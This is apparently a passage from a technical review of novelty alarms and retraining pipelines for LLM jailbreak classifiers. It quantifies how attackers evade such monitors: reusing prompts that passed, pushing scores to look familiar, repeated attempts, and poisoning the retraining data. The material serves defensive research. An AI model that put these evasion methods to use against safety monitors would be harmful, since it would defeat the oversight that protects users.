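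## When attackers adapt: why the training distribution does not stay stable

Resetting a threshold on fresh harmless traffic deals with changes in the model and in ordinary use. It does little about changes in the attacks, because attackers can find out what gets through and adjust what they send.

### What calibration promises

Write P for the distribution of harmless prompts in the calibration sample and Q for the distribution of attacks. The alarm's false-positive rate depends on P, and its true-positive rate depends on Q:

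FPR = Pr(MaxLogit(x) ≤ τ) for x drawn from P

TPR = Pr(MaxLogit(x) ≤ τ) for x drawn from Q

Calibration sets τ using P alone. If future harmless prompts also come from P, the guarantee that Bates and colleagues prove limits the false-positive rate. It doesn't limit the true-positive rate, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on Q. A held-out-family test measures the true-positive rate for one particular Q, and the result applies to a live service only if real attackers send prompts like those in the test. The stable-distribution assumption is that both P and Q stay as they were when the team set and tested the alarm.

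*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) points out that the assumption of a stable training distribution can fail silently. A classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% produces no error message, because correct labels for live traffic arrive late or never. When the classifier flags few attacks, the people running the service can't tell from the alerts alone whether attacks are rare or the classifier is missing them.

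### Why no single score can promise detection

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, for almost any novelty score, there are other distributions of inputs that the score separates from the familiar one no better than chance.

For example, suppose harmless traffic consists of 100 equally common prompts, two with a MaxLogit of 3 and 98 with a MaxLogit of 8. An alarm that triggers on scores below 4.5 flags 2% of this traffic. Now suppose an attacker has two harmful prompts, one that scores 3 and one that scores 8, and sends the first 2% of the time and the second 98% of the time. The alarm flags 2% of the attacks, the same rate as for harmless prompts, and the two rates would match at any other threshold too. The attacker can also send only the second prompt, which the alarm never flags.

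The proof shows that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that they contain working jailbreaks. Harmful text does sometimes score as familiar, though, even when nobody has tried to manipulate the score, as with the web attacks that Kisielewicz and colleagues' classifier missed with high confidence.

A second result from Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath applies when the same input can come from either distribution. If harmless users and attackers sometimes send the same text, any score computed from the text alone will lead to some errors. For example, a classifier produces the same logits for a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, whether a worried parent or a poisoner asks it.

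Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, reach a similar conclusion for inputs from new classes. They prove that no method can learn to detect every kind of novelty when familiar and novel inputs may overlap, and that detection can be impossible even without overlap. They also identify favourable cases, such as images that differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) gives a detector that works when a minimum distance separates familiar from novel inputs. Encoded text may lie that far from ordinary prompts, but an attacker who knows that the distance matters will try to reduce it.

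Tuning a score to detect one kind of unfamiliar input can make it worse at detecting others, as Li and colleagues found in an experiment on photographs. They recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one unfamiliar collection. With one of their networks, this improved detection of that collection but made detection of other unfamiliar collections much worse. Similarly, a team that tunes its detector on last month's jailbreak could make it worse at detecting next month's.

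### Three kinds of change

Traffic can change because harmless users change their habits, because attackers invent methods without knowing or caring about the alarm, or because attackers keep the methods that get past it. Each kind of change affects the scores differently.

Suppose the maximum logits of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so a threshold of 4.5 flags about 1% of them. Suppose also that the maximum logits of a new attack family have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.

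| Situation | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| When the team tests the alarm | 1% | 69% |
| Harmless traffic drifts to a mean of 7 | 5% | 69% |
| Attackers switch to a method with a mean of 6 | 1% | 7% |
| Attackers reuse only prompts that passed | 1% | 0% |

**Drift in harmless traffic** is the easiest of these to notice because false alarms become more common. Leong found that false alarms from a monitor of classifier scores rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic when its threshold wasn't set using representative traffic. Resetting the threshold corrects the false-positive rate but can reduce detection. In the example, the new threshold would be 3.5, and the alarm would catch only 31% of the attack family, down from 69%.

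New attack methods can raise or lower MaxLogit scores. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial guardrail that faced 15 new threat scenarios in two months. Some were familiar harms in an unfamiliar form, which a novelty alarm is designed to catch. Others were ordinary-looking requests for a kind of harm that the guardrail had never been trained to recognise, such as help with gambling. MaxLogit will probably be high for these requests, because the wording is ordinary and the classifier was trained to treat the topic as harmless.

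**Selection by attackers** requires no new prompts. In the example, 31% of the original family scores above 4.5 and gets past the alarm. If attackers share only those prompts, the attacks' average score rises from 4 to about 5.1, and the alarm catches none of them. A classifier normally gives the same text the same logits each time, so a prompt that passed once will pass again unless the team changes the classifier or the threshold.

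### Why attacks collected after deployment mislead

Selection also distorts what the team learns from its own records, which over-represent the attacks that the alarm caught. Attackers are more likely to keep using the ones it missed.

Suppose attackers send 1,000 prompts that the classifier labels safe. The alarm flags 400 of them, reviewers confirm all 400, and users later report 30 of the other 600. The team knows of 430 attacks, of which the alarm caught 400, so the alarm's detection rate appears to be 93% when it is actually 40%.

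Retraining on those 430 prompts would mostly teach the classifier about attacks that the alarm already catches. Ming and colleagues make this criticism of *AdaptiveGuard*, the GPT-2 guard discussed earlier. It adapts only when its novelty detector fires, so harmful requests that look like ordinary traffic may never enter its training data. Several of them work for the company that sells the competing guardrail, but their objection follows from AdaptiveGuard's design. That company learned about missed harm categories mainly from customer reports.

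### Repeated attempts

Suppose an alarm catches 90% of attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and nothing else stands in the attacker's way. A single attempt passes unflagged 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

If the service blocks whatever the alarm flags and does nothing else, a 90% detection rate is a weak defence against a persistent attacker who needs only one good answer, because they can expect to get it after about ten attempts.

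The same attacker sets off nine alarms on average before the first success. In general, with a detection rate of d, the average is d/(1 − d):

| Detection rate | At least one of ten attempts passes | Average alarms before first success | Chance of success with no earlier alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 0.25 | 80% |
| 40% | 99.99% | 0.7 | 60% |
| 60% | 99.4% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 65% | 9 | 10% |
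| 99% | 10% | 99 | 1% |

An alarm with a 90% detection rate can therefore be poor at blocking attacks but still provide good warning of them. The warnings help only if the service links them to the same person and responds before an attempt succeeds. That may be possible when someone types prompts by hand, but a program can make ten attempts in seconds.

The number of alarms also has to be clearly higher than the number expected from false positives. At a 1% false-positive rate, a harmless user who sends 1,000 prompts sets off ten alarms on average. Nine alarms in ten prompts are therefore much stronger evidence than nine in a thousand. However, a harmless Swahili speaker could also set off nine alarms in ten prompts if Swahili is flagged as novel.

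The 90% row is optimistic for jailbreaks. Tehabsim and colleagues found a best average detection rate of just over 40% at a 1% false-positive rate. At that detection rate, an attacker sets off fewer than one alarm on average before succeeding, and usually sets off none.

### Where independence fails

Ten copies of one prompt, or ten variations on one template, amount to little more than one attempt. Suppose the 90% figure is an average over ten equally common attack families, and the alarm always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. An attacker who starts with the tenth family succeeds immediately and sets off no alarms, while one who starts with any other family sets off an alarm on every attempt until they switch to the tenth.

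Attackers also learn from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of passing the classifier on the first attempt, and that chance rises by ten percentage points with each failure. The attacker then triggers an average of 2.7 alarms before the first success, compared with nine if the chance stayed at 10%, and always succeeds within ten attempts.

How quickly attackers learn depends partly on what the service reveals. When it blocks a prompt, the attacker knows at once that the prompt has failed. Sending a flagged prompt to a second check with no visible change reveals less, at least until that check leads to a refusal. This is another reason to use a novelty score to escalate prompts instead of refusing them.

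Finally, the calculation stops at the first success, but the attacker can then reuse or share the prompt, and the alarm may give no further warning.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime*, by Piet and colleagues, provides the best evidence of how quickly jailbreak detectors become outdated. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and tested it on the next nine. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

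Weekly retraining almost eliminated the problem, even when the detector labelled each week's prompts itself. Retrained on its own labels, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, as many as a version retrained on human labels. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.8%. Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the previous week's detector could still recognise most of them.

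The detector's confidence on each day's hardest jailbreaks fell gradually over the months, which is encouraging for MaxLogit. If a family of jailbreaks drifts like this, the classifier should have low confidence on the family's prompts for a period before it confidently labels them harmless, and a MaxLogit alarm could flag them during that period.

Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least sure about did not improve detection. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.8% after retraining on all the new data. It caught 97.8% after retraining on the most uncertain half and 96.8% after retraining on the most uncertain tenth. The detector labeled these prompts itself, and its labels are least reliable when it is unsure, so human labels might have given a better result. Still, a team that uses a MaxLogit alarm to select training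 data should also include prompts that the alarm didn't flag.

The test probably understates how quickly a detector would become outdated in a live service. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 templates with different harmful requests. Each template appears about 40 times on average, so a detector retrained every week is tested on many prompts whose templates it has already learned. The researchers sampled these templates according to users' votes on a jailbreak-sharing website, so methods that worked against the chatbots of 2023 are overrepresented. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to get around it. The benchmark therefore includes the first two kinds of change but not selection against the detector.

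The self-retraining detector handled sudden changes much less well. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the benchmark, it caught 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of optimised-suffix prompts. Retraining on its own labels couldn't correct this, because the detector would label most of the new attacks harmless and then learn from those labels.

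A check based on what a prompt does generalised better than one based on how it looks. When a reply was harmful, the researchers' second system separated the suspected jailbreak from the request and tried it with ten other harmful requests. It flagged the prompt if the replies contained at least five kinds of harm. The system caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the optimised suffixes, with a false-positive rate of about 1% on the benchmark's harmless prompts. An attacker can freely reword a general-purpose jailbreak, but it still has to make the model comply.

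### A guarantee about attacks

A team can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms by calibrating the threshold using example attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for multi-turn conversations. Its system scores the conversation after each turn and stops it when the score passes a threshold. If the developer asks for 95% protection, the method guarantees at least a 95% chance of stopping a new malicious conversation before the user sees a harmful reply.

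The guarantee requires the new conversation and the calibration conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. This allows attackers to adapt from one turn to the next within a conversation, but each new conversation must come from the same source as the calibration set. For example, if the calibration conversations came from red teams picked at random from a fixed pool, the new one must too, and real attackers don't come from that pool.

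The researchers tested what happens when this condition fails. They had an AI attacker use 13 strategies, calibrated the system on ten and tested it on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but sometimes failed, for example when the underlying classifier was Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. With all 13 strategies in the calibration data, they had found no violations in 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier.

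This is a fairly good result against unfamiliar strategies, but nobody had designed the three strategies to defeat *Conf-Guard*. The test therefore covers new methods but not attackers who keep whatever gets past the system. The system also doesn't use MaxLogit. Its scores come from a classifier's estimated probability of a jailbreak and from the distance between a turn and its nearest harmless examples.

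A guarantee about attacks does not limit how many harmless conversations are stopped, so a system that stopped every conversation would satisfy it. When the researchers instead set thresholds to stop 5% of harmless conversations and checked after each reply, the best version missed between 3% and 13% of attacks in the four datasets that an AI attacker generated. In the two datasets that combined human-written attacks with real harmless conversations, it missed 20% and 47%. Results on machine-generated attacks may therefore be a poor guide to human ones.

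### Deliberate manipulation of MaxLogit

The clearest test of MaxLogit against deliberate manipulation used images. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, took one of Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet networks. They altered the images' pixels, within a fixed limit, to raise or lower the maximum logit. The table gives the AUROC for separating new classes from known ones, with a simple kind of alteration and a more refined one:

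| Images altered | Simple | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| New classes, to look familiar | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Known classes, to look new | 0.34 | 0.06 |

An AUROC of 0.01 means that in 99% of pairs, the detector scored the image from a new class as more familiar than the image from a known class.

Raising the score was easier than lowering it. With the simple alterations, the typical image from a new class had a higher maximum logit than 99% of the original test images. The opposite alteration couldn't push the typical familiar image into the lowest 1%. This makes sense because raising MaxLogit takes only one high logit, while lowering it requires every logit to be low.

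The outcome also depended on which images the researchers altered. When they tried to raise the score of every image, including those from known classes, the ranking stayed mostly the same because scores rose for both known and new classes. Misuse is closer to the case in the table, since attackers alter only their own prompts.

An attacker can hide an attack on a misuse classifier from the MaxLogit alarm by making it look familiar, or flood the second check with false alarms by making harmless prompts look new. Hiding an attack may take little extra work when the classifier has only two labels and the mean logit is stable, because a sufficiently confident "safe" verdict gets the attack past both the classifier and the alarm.

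The image results come from one dataset and one network, and the researchers had full access to the network's parameters. Text is also harder to adjust than pixels because an attacker has to change whole tokens and still get a useful answer. There appears to be no later test of MaxLogit on manipulated text.

Leong provides the closest evidence, from safety classifiers that read text. Ready-made jailbreak templates got past the fine-tuned classifiers only 1% of the time, but attacks optimised against a particular classifier produced harmful prompts that it scored as safe. Fomin reports that Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past twelve other recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

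In Leong's tests, a second classifier that the attacker hadn't targeted still helped. Comparing the two classifiers' scores exposed 37 of 49 successful attacks when the second classifier was Llama Guard, and 46 of 49 with the best alternative. But the protection weakened when the attacker targeted both classifiers. In a test on 20 prompts, an attacker with full access to two related models got both to give an unsafe probability below 50% on 11 prompts. A MaxLogit alarm is easier to anticipate than a second classifier because it is computed from the same logits that the attacker is already trying to change.

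## Responding to an alarm: review, traffic monitoring and retraining

Attackers keep using whatever gets past a filter, so a novelty alarm is worth running only if its flags soon lead to a better classifier. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Group the flagged prompts by similarity.
2. Have a stronger model, and then people, judge whether each group is harmful.
3. Label the confirmed attacks, along with harmless prompts that resemble them.
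4. Retrain the classifier on both.
5. Test the new classifier on every attack family and reset the alarm threshold before release.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this procedure with MaxLogit. Ming and colleagues describe the closest working system, at Sangfor, the Chinese company that sells the guardrail discussed in the previous section.

### Grouping similar flags

Sangfor's system scores each conversation by the average cosine distance between its embedding and those of the ten nearest training examples. It then clusters the conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data's own scores. Once a cluster has at least 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the service, or noise.

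Grouping takes little compute because it runs only on flagged prompts. The minimum cluster size spares reviewers from reading one-off oddities, but it also delays review. If attackers send a new jailbreak ten times a day and the alarm flags 40% of the attempts, a cluster needs about eight days to reach 30 members. MaxLogit scores aren't enough to group prompts, because two prompts that both score 3.2 may have nothing else in common. A team would need embeddings or the classifier's internal features.

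Sangfor uses its novelty score only to find new harmful topics. To find new jailbreak techniques, its staff rely on customer reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable because the techniques vary so much. They don't report a test of this, but their judgement is discouraging because they run a novelty score on live traffic.

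### Judging the flags

In the earlier example of a million prompts a day, the alarm flagged 40 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts. At one minute per prompt, people would need about 167 hours to read a day's flags. Suppose a stronger model reads them first, recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless prompts. It would pass on 36 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, which one person could read in a little over two hours. Grouping similar prompts would save further time, because a reviewer could read only a few from each group.

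A disguise that gets past the classifier may also get past the stronger model. The second system in *JailbreaksOverTime* instead tests what a suspected jailbreak does by combining it with ten other harmful requests. Of the jailbreaks that the main detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful reply, and the second system caught three-quarters of those. Each test requires ten extra replies, so the system tests only prompts that have already drawn a harmful reply. It can therefore help a team learn about a jailbreak, but it doesn't prevent the first harmful reply.

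Services that check both prompts and replies have another source of retraining examples. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), when the prompt check misses a jailbreak and the reply check catches it, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the prompt check's next update. This method needs no novelty score, but it can't find attacks that both checks miss.

### Counting flags over time

Most flags are false, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but a rise in the number of flags can be much stronger evidence. When the number of flags is large, random variation is small relative to the total, so the flags added by repeated use of a new jailbreak are easier to detect.

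Suppose an alarm normally flags 1.0% of 100,000 prompts a day, and one day it flags 1.2%. If prompts are independent, the standard error of the daily rate is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 100,000) = 0.00031, or about 0.03 percentage points

The rise of 0.2 points is 6.4 standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. If the 1.0% comes from only one earlier day, it has its own sampling error, and the rise is about 4.3 standard errors, which is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

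The 200 extra flags could come from about 500 new attacks, if the alarm catches 40% of them, or from 200 harmless prompts in a language that the alarm nearly always flags. A slight drift in ordinary traffic would have the same effect. If harmless prompts have an average MaxLogit of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.5, as in the earlier example, a fall in the average to 7.9 would raise the flag rate from about 1.0% to 1.2%. The standard error helps rule out chance, but someone still has to read the prompts to find out what changed.

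The formula also requires prompts to be independent, but people resend and reword them. If flags arrive in bunches of ten, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 100 instead of 31, and 200 extra flags are only two standard deviations above normal. A team should therefore measure how much the count varies between ordinary days, and compare each day with the same day in other weeks if use follows a weekly pattern.

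A small attack can easily go unnoticed in the overall count of flags. In the million-prompt example, the 40 flagged attacks come on top of about 10,000 false flags, and that number varies by about 100 from day to day even if prompts are independent. But if all 40 fall into a group that normally gets five flags a day, that group's count rises to 45. Counting within groups is far more sensitive, but it gives more chances for false alarms. With 200 groups, each with a 0.1% daily chance of a false alarm, the team should expect one about every five days.

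### Detecting a switch to an unseen method

Qian and colleagues, whose detector the section on held-out tests introduced, treat this problem of repeated checking more formally. One version, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. Take the protected model's internal representation of each prompt and compress it to at most 32 numbers.
2. Measure its Mahalanobis distance from each known attack method.
3. Turn each distance into a p-value, using calibration prompts from that method.
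4. For each known method, average −log p over the last ten prompts.
5. Take the smallest average, which belongs to the known method that fits best.
6. Raise an alarm if this number reaches a threshold three times in a row.

The p-value has the same form as in Bates and colleagues' procedure, but it counts the calibration prompts that are at least as far from the method as the new prompt is.

Suppose the known methods are role-play and encoded text. Typical role-play prompts might have p-values of 0.5 for role-play and 0.01 for encoded text, which give −log p values of 0.7 and 4.6. The smaller value, 0.7, is below the main experiment's threshold of 2.56, so there is no alarm. Prompts from a new method might have p-values of 0.05 and 0.01, which give 3.0 and 4.6. The smaller value is now above the threshold, and the detector raises an alarm if this continues.

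Qian and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms at any one chosen moment. It applies when the last 12 prompts all come from one known method and the threshold τ is above that method's average −log p, written μ:

probability of a false alarm ≤ exp(−22(τ − μ)² / b²), where b = log(n + 1) and n is the number of calibration prompts for that method

With 100 calibration prompts, a μ of 1 and a τ of 2.56, the limit is about 8%. Detection provably becomes nearly certain as the window grows if the new method's average −log p exceeds the threshold for every known method. This guarantee doesn't cover a new method that looks like a known one in the compressed representation.

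The proof covers only a single moment, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every check. Requiring three high readings in a row removes many isolated errors. Qian and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance of a false alarm across a whole stream by adding up the limits for each moment, but the sum soon becomes too large to be useful. In their main experiment, they chose thresholds by trial on validation streams of 1,000 prompts, so that at most 1% of streams from a single known method and at most 5% of streams that switched between known methods set off an alarm. This doesn't guarantee the same rates on new streams.

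The other version, SR-DKW, keeps a running total of evidence over the whole stream. The total tends to grow when prompts fit every known method badly and to shrink when they fit one well. Qian and colleagues don't prove a false-alarm guarantee for it. In the main experiment, neither version raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Switches between known methods set off Persist-3 in 0.6% of streams and SR-DKW in 0.3%. Persist-3 caught 46% of switches to an unseen method, and SR-DKW caught 65%.

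In a follow-up experiment with fixed thresholds, lengthening the streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts raised the share of streams with a false alarm from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3 and from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW. A detector that passes a short test may therefore raise too many false alarms when it runs continuously.

Mixed traffic is a greater obstacle. When the stream switched between known methods every five prompts, Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 61% of streams, because no single method accounted for all of the last ten prompts. Real services receive prompts from many attackers at once, mixed with far more harmless ones. A team could run the detector only on confirmed attacks, but that would leave out attacks that the classifier missed and nobody noticed. The detector might work better on the prompts from one suspicious account.

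### Comparing whole batches

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of recent prompts and a reference batch could have come from the same distribution. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies such a test to a language model's internal activations. The reference batch contains no attacks, and the test needs no examples of known jailbreaks. It produces an anomaly score and identifies the features that differ between the batches, which could help reviewers decide which prompts to read first.

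On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also found two groups of jailbreaks, elaborately framed requests and direct requests, with almost unrelated activation patterns. The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so a difference between batches could reflect a change in writing style.

The paper identifies dilution by harmless traffic as a central difficulty, though its abstract doesn't give the smallest share of attacks that the test can detect. A simplified calculation shows how quickly dilution becomes a problem. Suppose attacks differ from harmless prompts by d standard deviations on some feature and make up a share π of a batch of n prompts. They shift the batch average by πd standard deviations, while the average has a standard error of 1/√n. To make the shift three standard errors, the batch must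 contain:

n = (3 / (πd))² prompts

| Share of attacks | Prompts needed if d = 3 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 100 million |

If attacks are ten times rarer, the team needs a batch 100 times as large to detect them. This calculation assumes that the team already knows which feature to examine and that harmless traffic doesn't change. With 100 million prompts, even a tiny change in ordinary use would be statistically significant. Tests that focus on extreme values may need fewer prompts, but very rare attacks will remain hard to find unless the team first narrows the traffic, for example by topic or account.

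### Labelling, retraining and recalibrating

After staff confirm a threat, Sangfor's system uses at least 30 real examples to generate about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, it rewrites harmful and harmless requests in the new style so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat the style as a sign of an attack. The system then keeps more of the examples that the current classifier gets wrong. Ming and colleagues found that a classifier tends to either block or allow nearly everything when it faces an unfamiliar threat.

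Adapting to a new threat this way reportedly takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. It retrains a fairly small model of 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger classifier could take longer to retrain.

Retraining a detector on its own labels is cheaper than using human labels, but riskier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, it worked well after a month of human-labelled data. With only one week, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained and 99.8% for one retrained on human labels. The difference between the first two figures is small and comes from single runs, but self-labelling brought no benefit there.

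After retraining, the alarm's threshold and any reference data also need updating. Sangfor recomputes its novelty threshold with each new classifier, so that threats the classifier has learned are no longer flagged as new. Qian and colleagues advise calibrating a newly discovered method on prompts collected after the alarm, since the prompts that triggered it aren't a fair sample. They haven't tested this step.

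If reviewers find that a group of flagged inputs is harmless, the remedy depends on the score. With the Mahalanobis distance, adding 20 examples to the reference data removed most of the false alarms on Swahili. MaxLogit has no reference data to extend, so the team must retrain the classifier or exempt the group from the alarm, and attackers could exploit an exemption.

A team can check the updated classifier by running it on live traffic without letting it block anything, a method known as shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues used it to measure how much production traffic their final system would flag. This lets the team assess false alarms before they affect users, but the team must still retest the classifier on old attack families.

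### AdaptiveGuard's updates

The most encouraging results on learning from flagged prompts come from *AdaptiveGuard*, the small guard that detected jailbreaks well with the Mahalanobis distance. Yang, Fu and colleagues took 992 jailbreaks that the guard had correctly flagged as unfamiliar. For each of the ten attack methods, they kept 50 prompts for testing and used the rest to update the guard one prompt at a time. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

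The guard reached its best detection rate on a new method after a median of two updates, with a range of 2 to 38. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. The guard learned simple templates fastest. It took longer to learn Base64 and Zulu, and its detection rate on them often levelled off lower. The update and test prompts for each method used the same disguise, so the guard only had to recognise that disguise again, which makes the median of two less surprising.

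The guard's F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85% after the updates, changing by no more than 0.4 points, which suggests that it forgot little. But the score is easy to misread because about two-thirds of those prompts were unsafe. If F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class, a guard that labelled every prompt unsafe would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80%. When the researchers updated all the guard's parameters instead of using LoRA, it caught every test jailbreak, but its F1 was 80%, about the same as if it had blocked everything.

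Every prompt used for updating was already known to be a jailbreak, so false alarms never entered training. A live system wouldn't know which flagged prompts were jailbreaks. If it automatically labelled every flagged prompt in the million-prompt example as unsafe, more than 99% of those labels would be wrong. The test prompts also included no harmless Base64 or Zulu, so the experiment couldn't test whether the guard had started blocking those formats altogether, as Akhi's classifier largely did with encoded text.

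Yang, Fu and colleagues also updated a single guard on all ten methods in turn, and it caught every test prompt. They describe testing the guard on each method after training it on that method, so the results don't show whether it still recognised the first method after learning the tenth.

### What developers have published

Fast retraining after a new jailbreak predates these systems. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues generated many variations of a few observed jailbreaks and fine-tuned a classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted the method in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, published in 2025, and that OpenAI has proposed similar methods that use AI agents. It also shows that attackers can corrupt the retrained classifier by planting crafted prompts in its training data, so a team should inspect the generated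 examples as well as the original flags.

Rapid Response begins once someone has found a jailbreak, either by checking replies or from human reports. A novelty alarm could start it earlier, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have reported using one this way. The probe that screens traffic in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also triggers a second check, but it detects signs of misuse, not unfamiliarity. Sangfor is the only developer found to report using a novelty score to update a live filter, and its score measures distance from the training data instead of using the classifier's logits.
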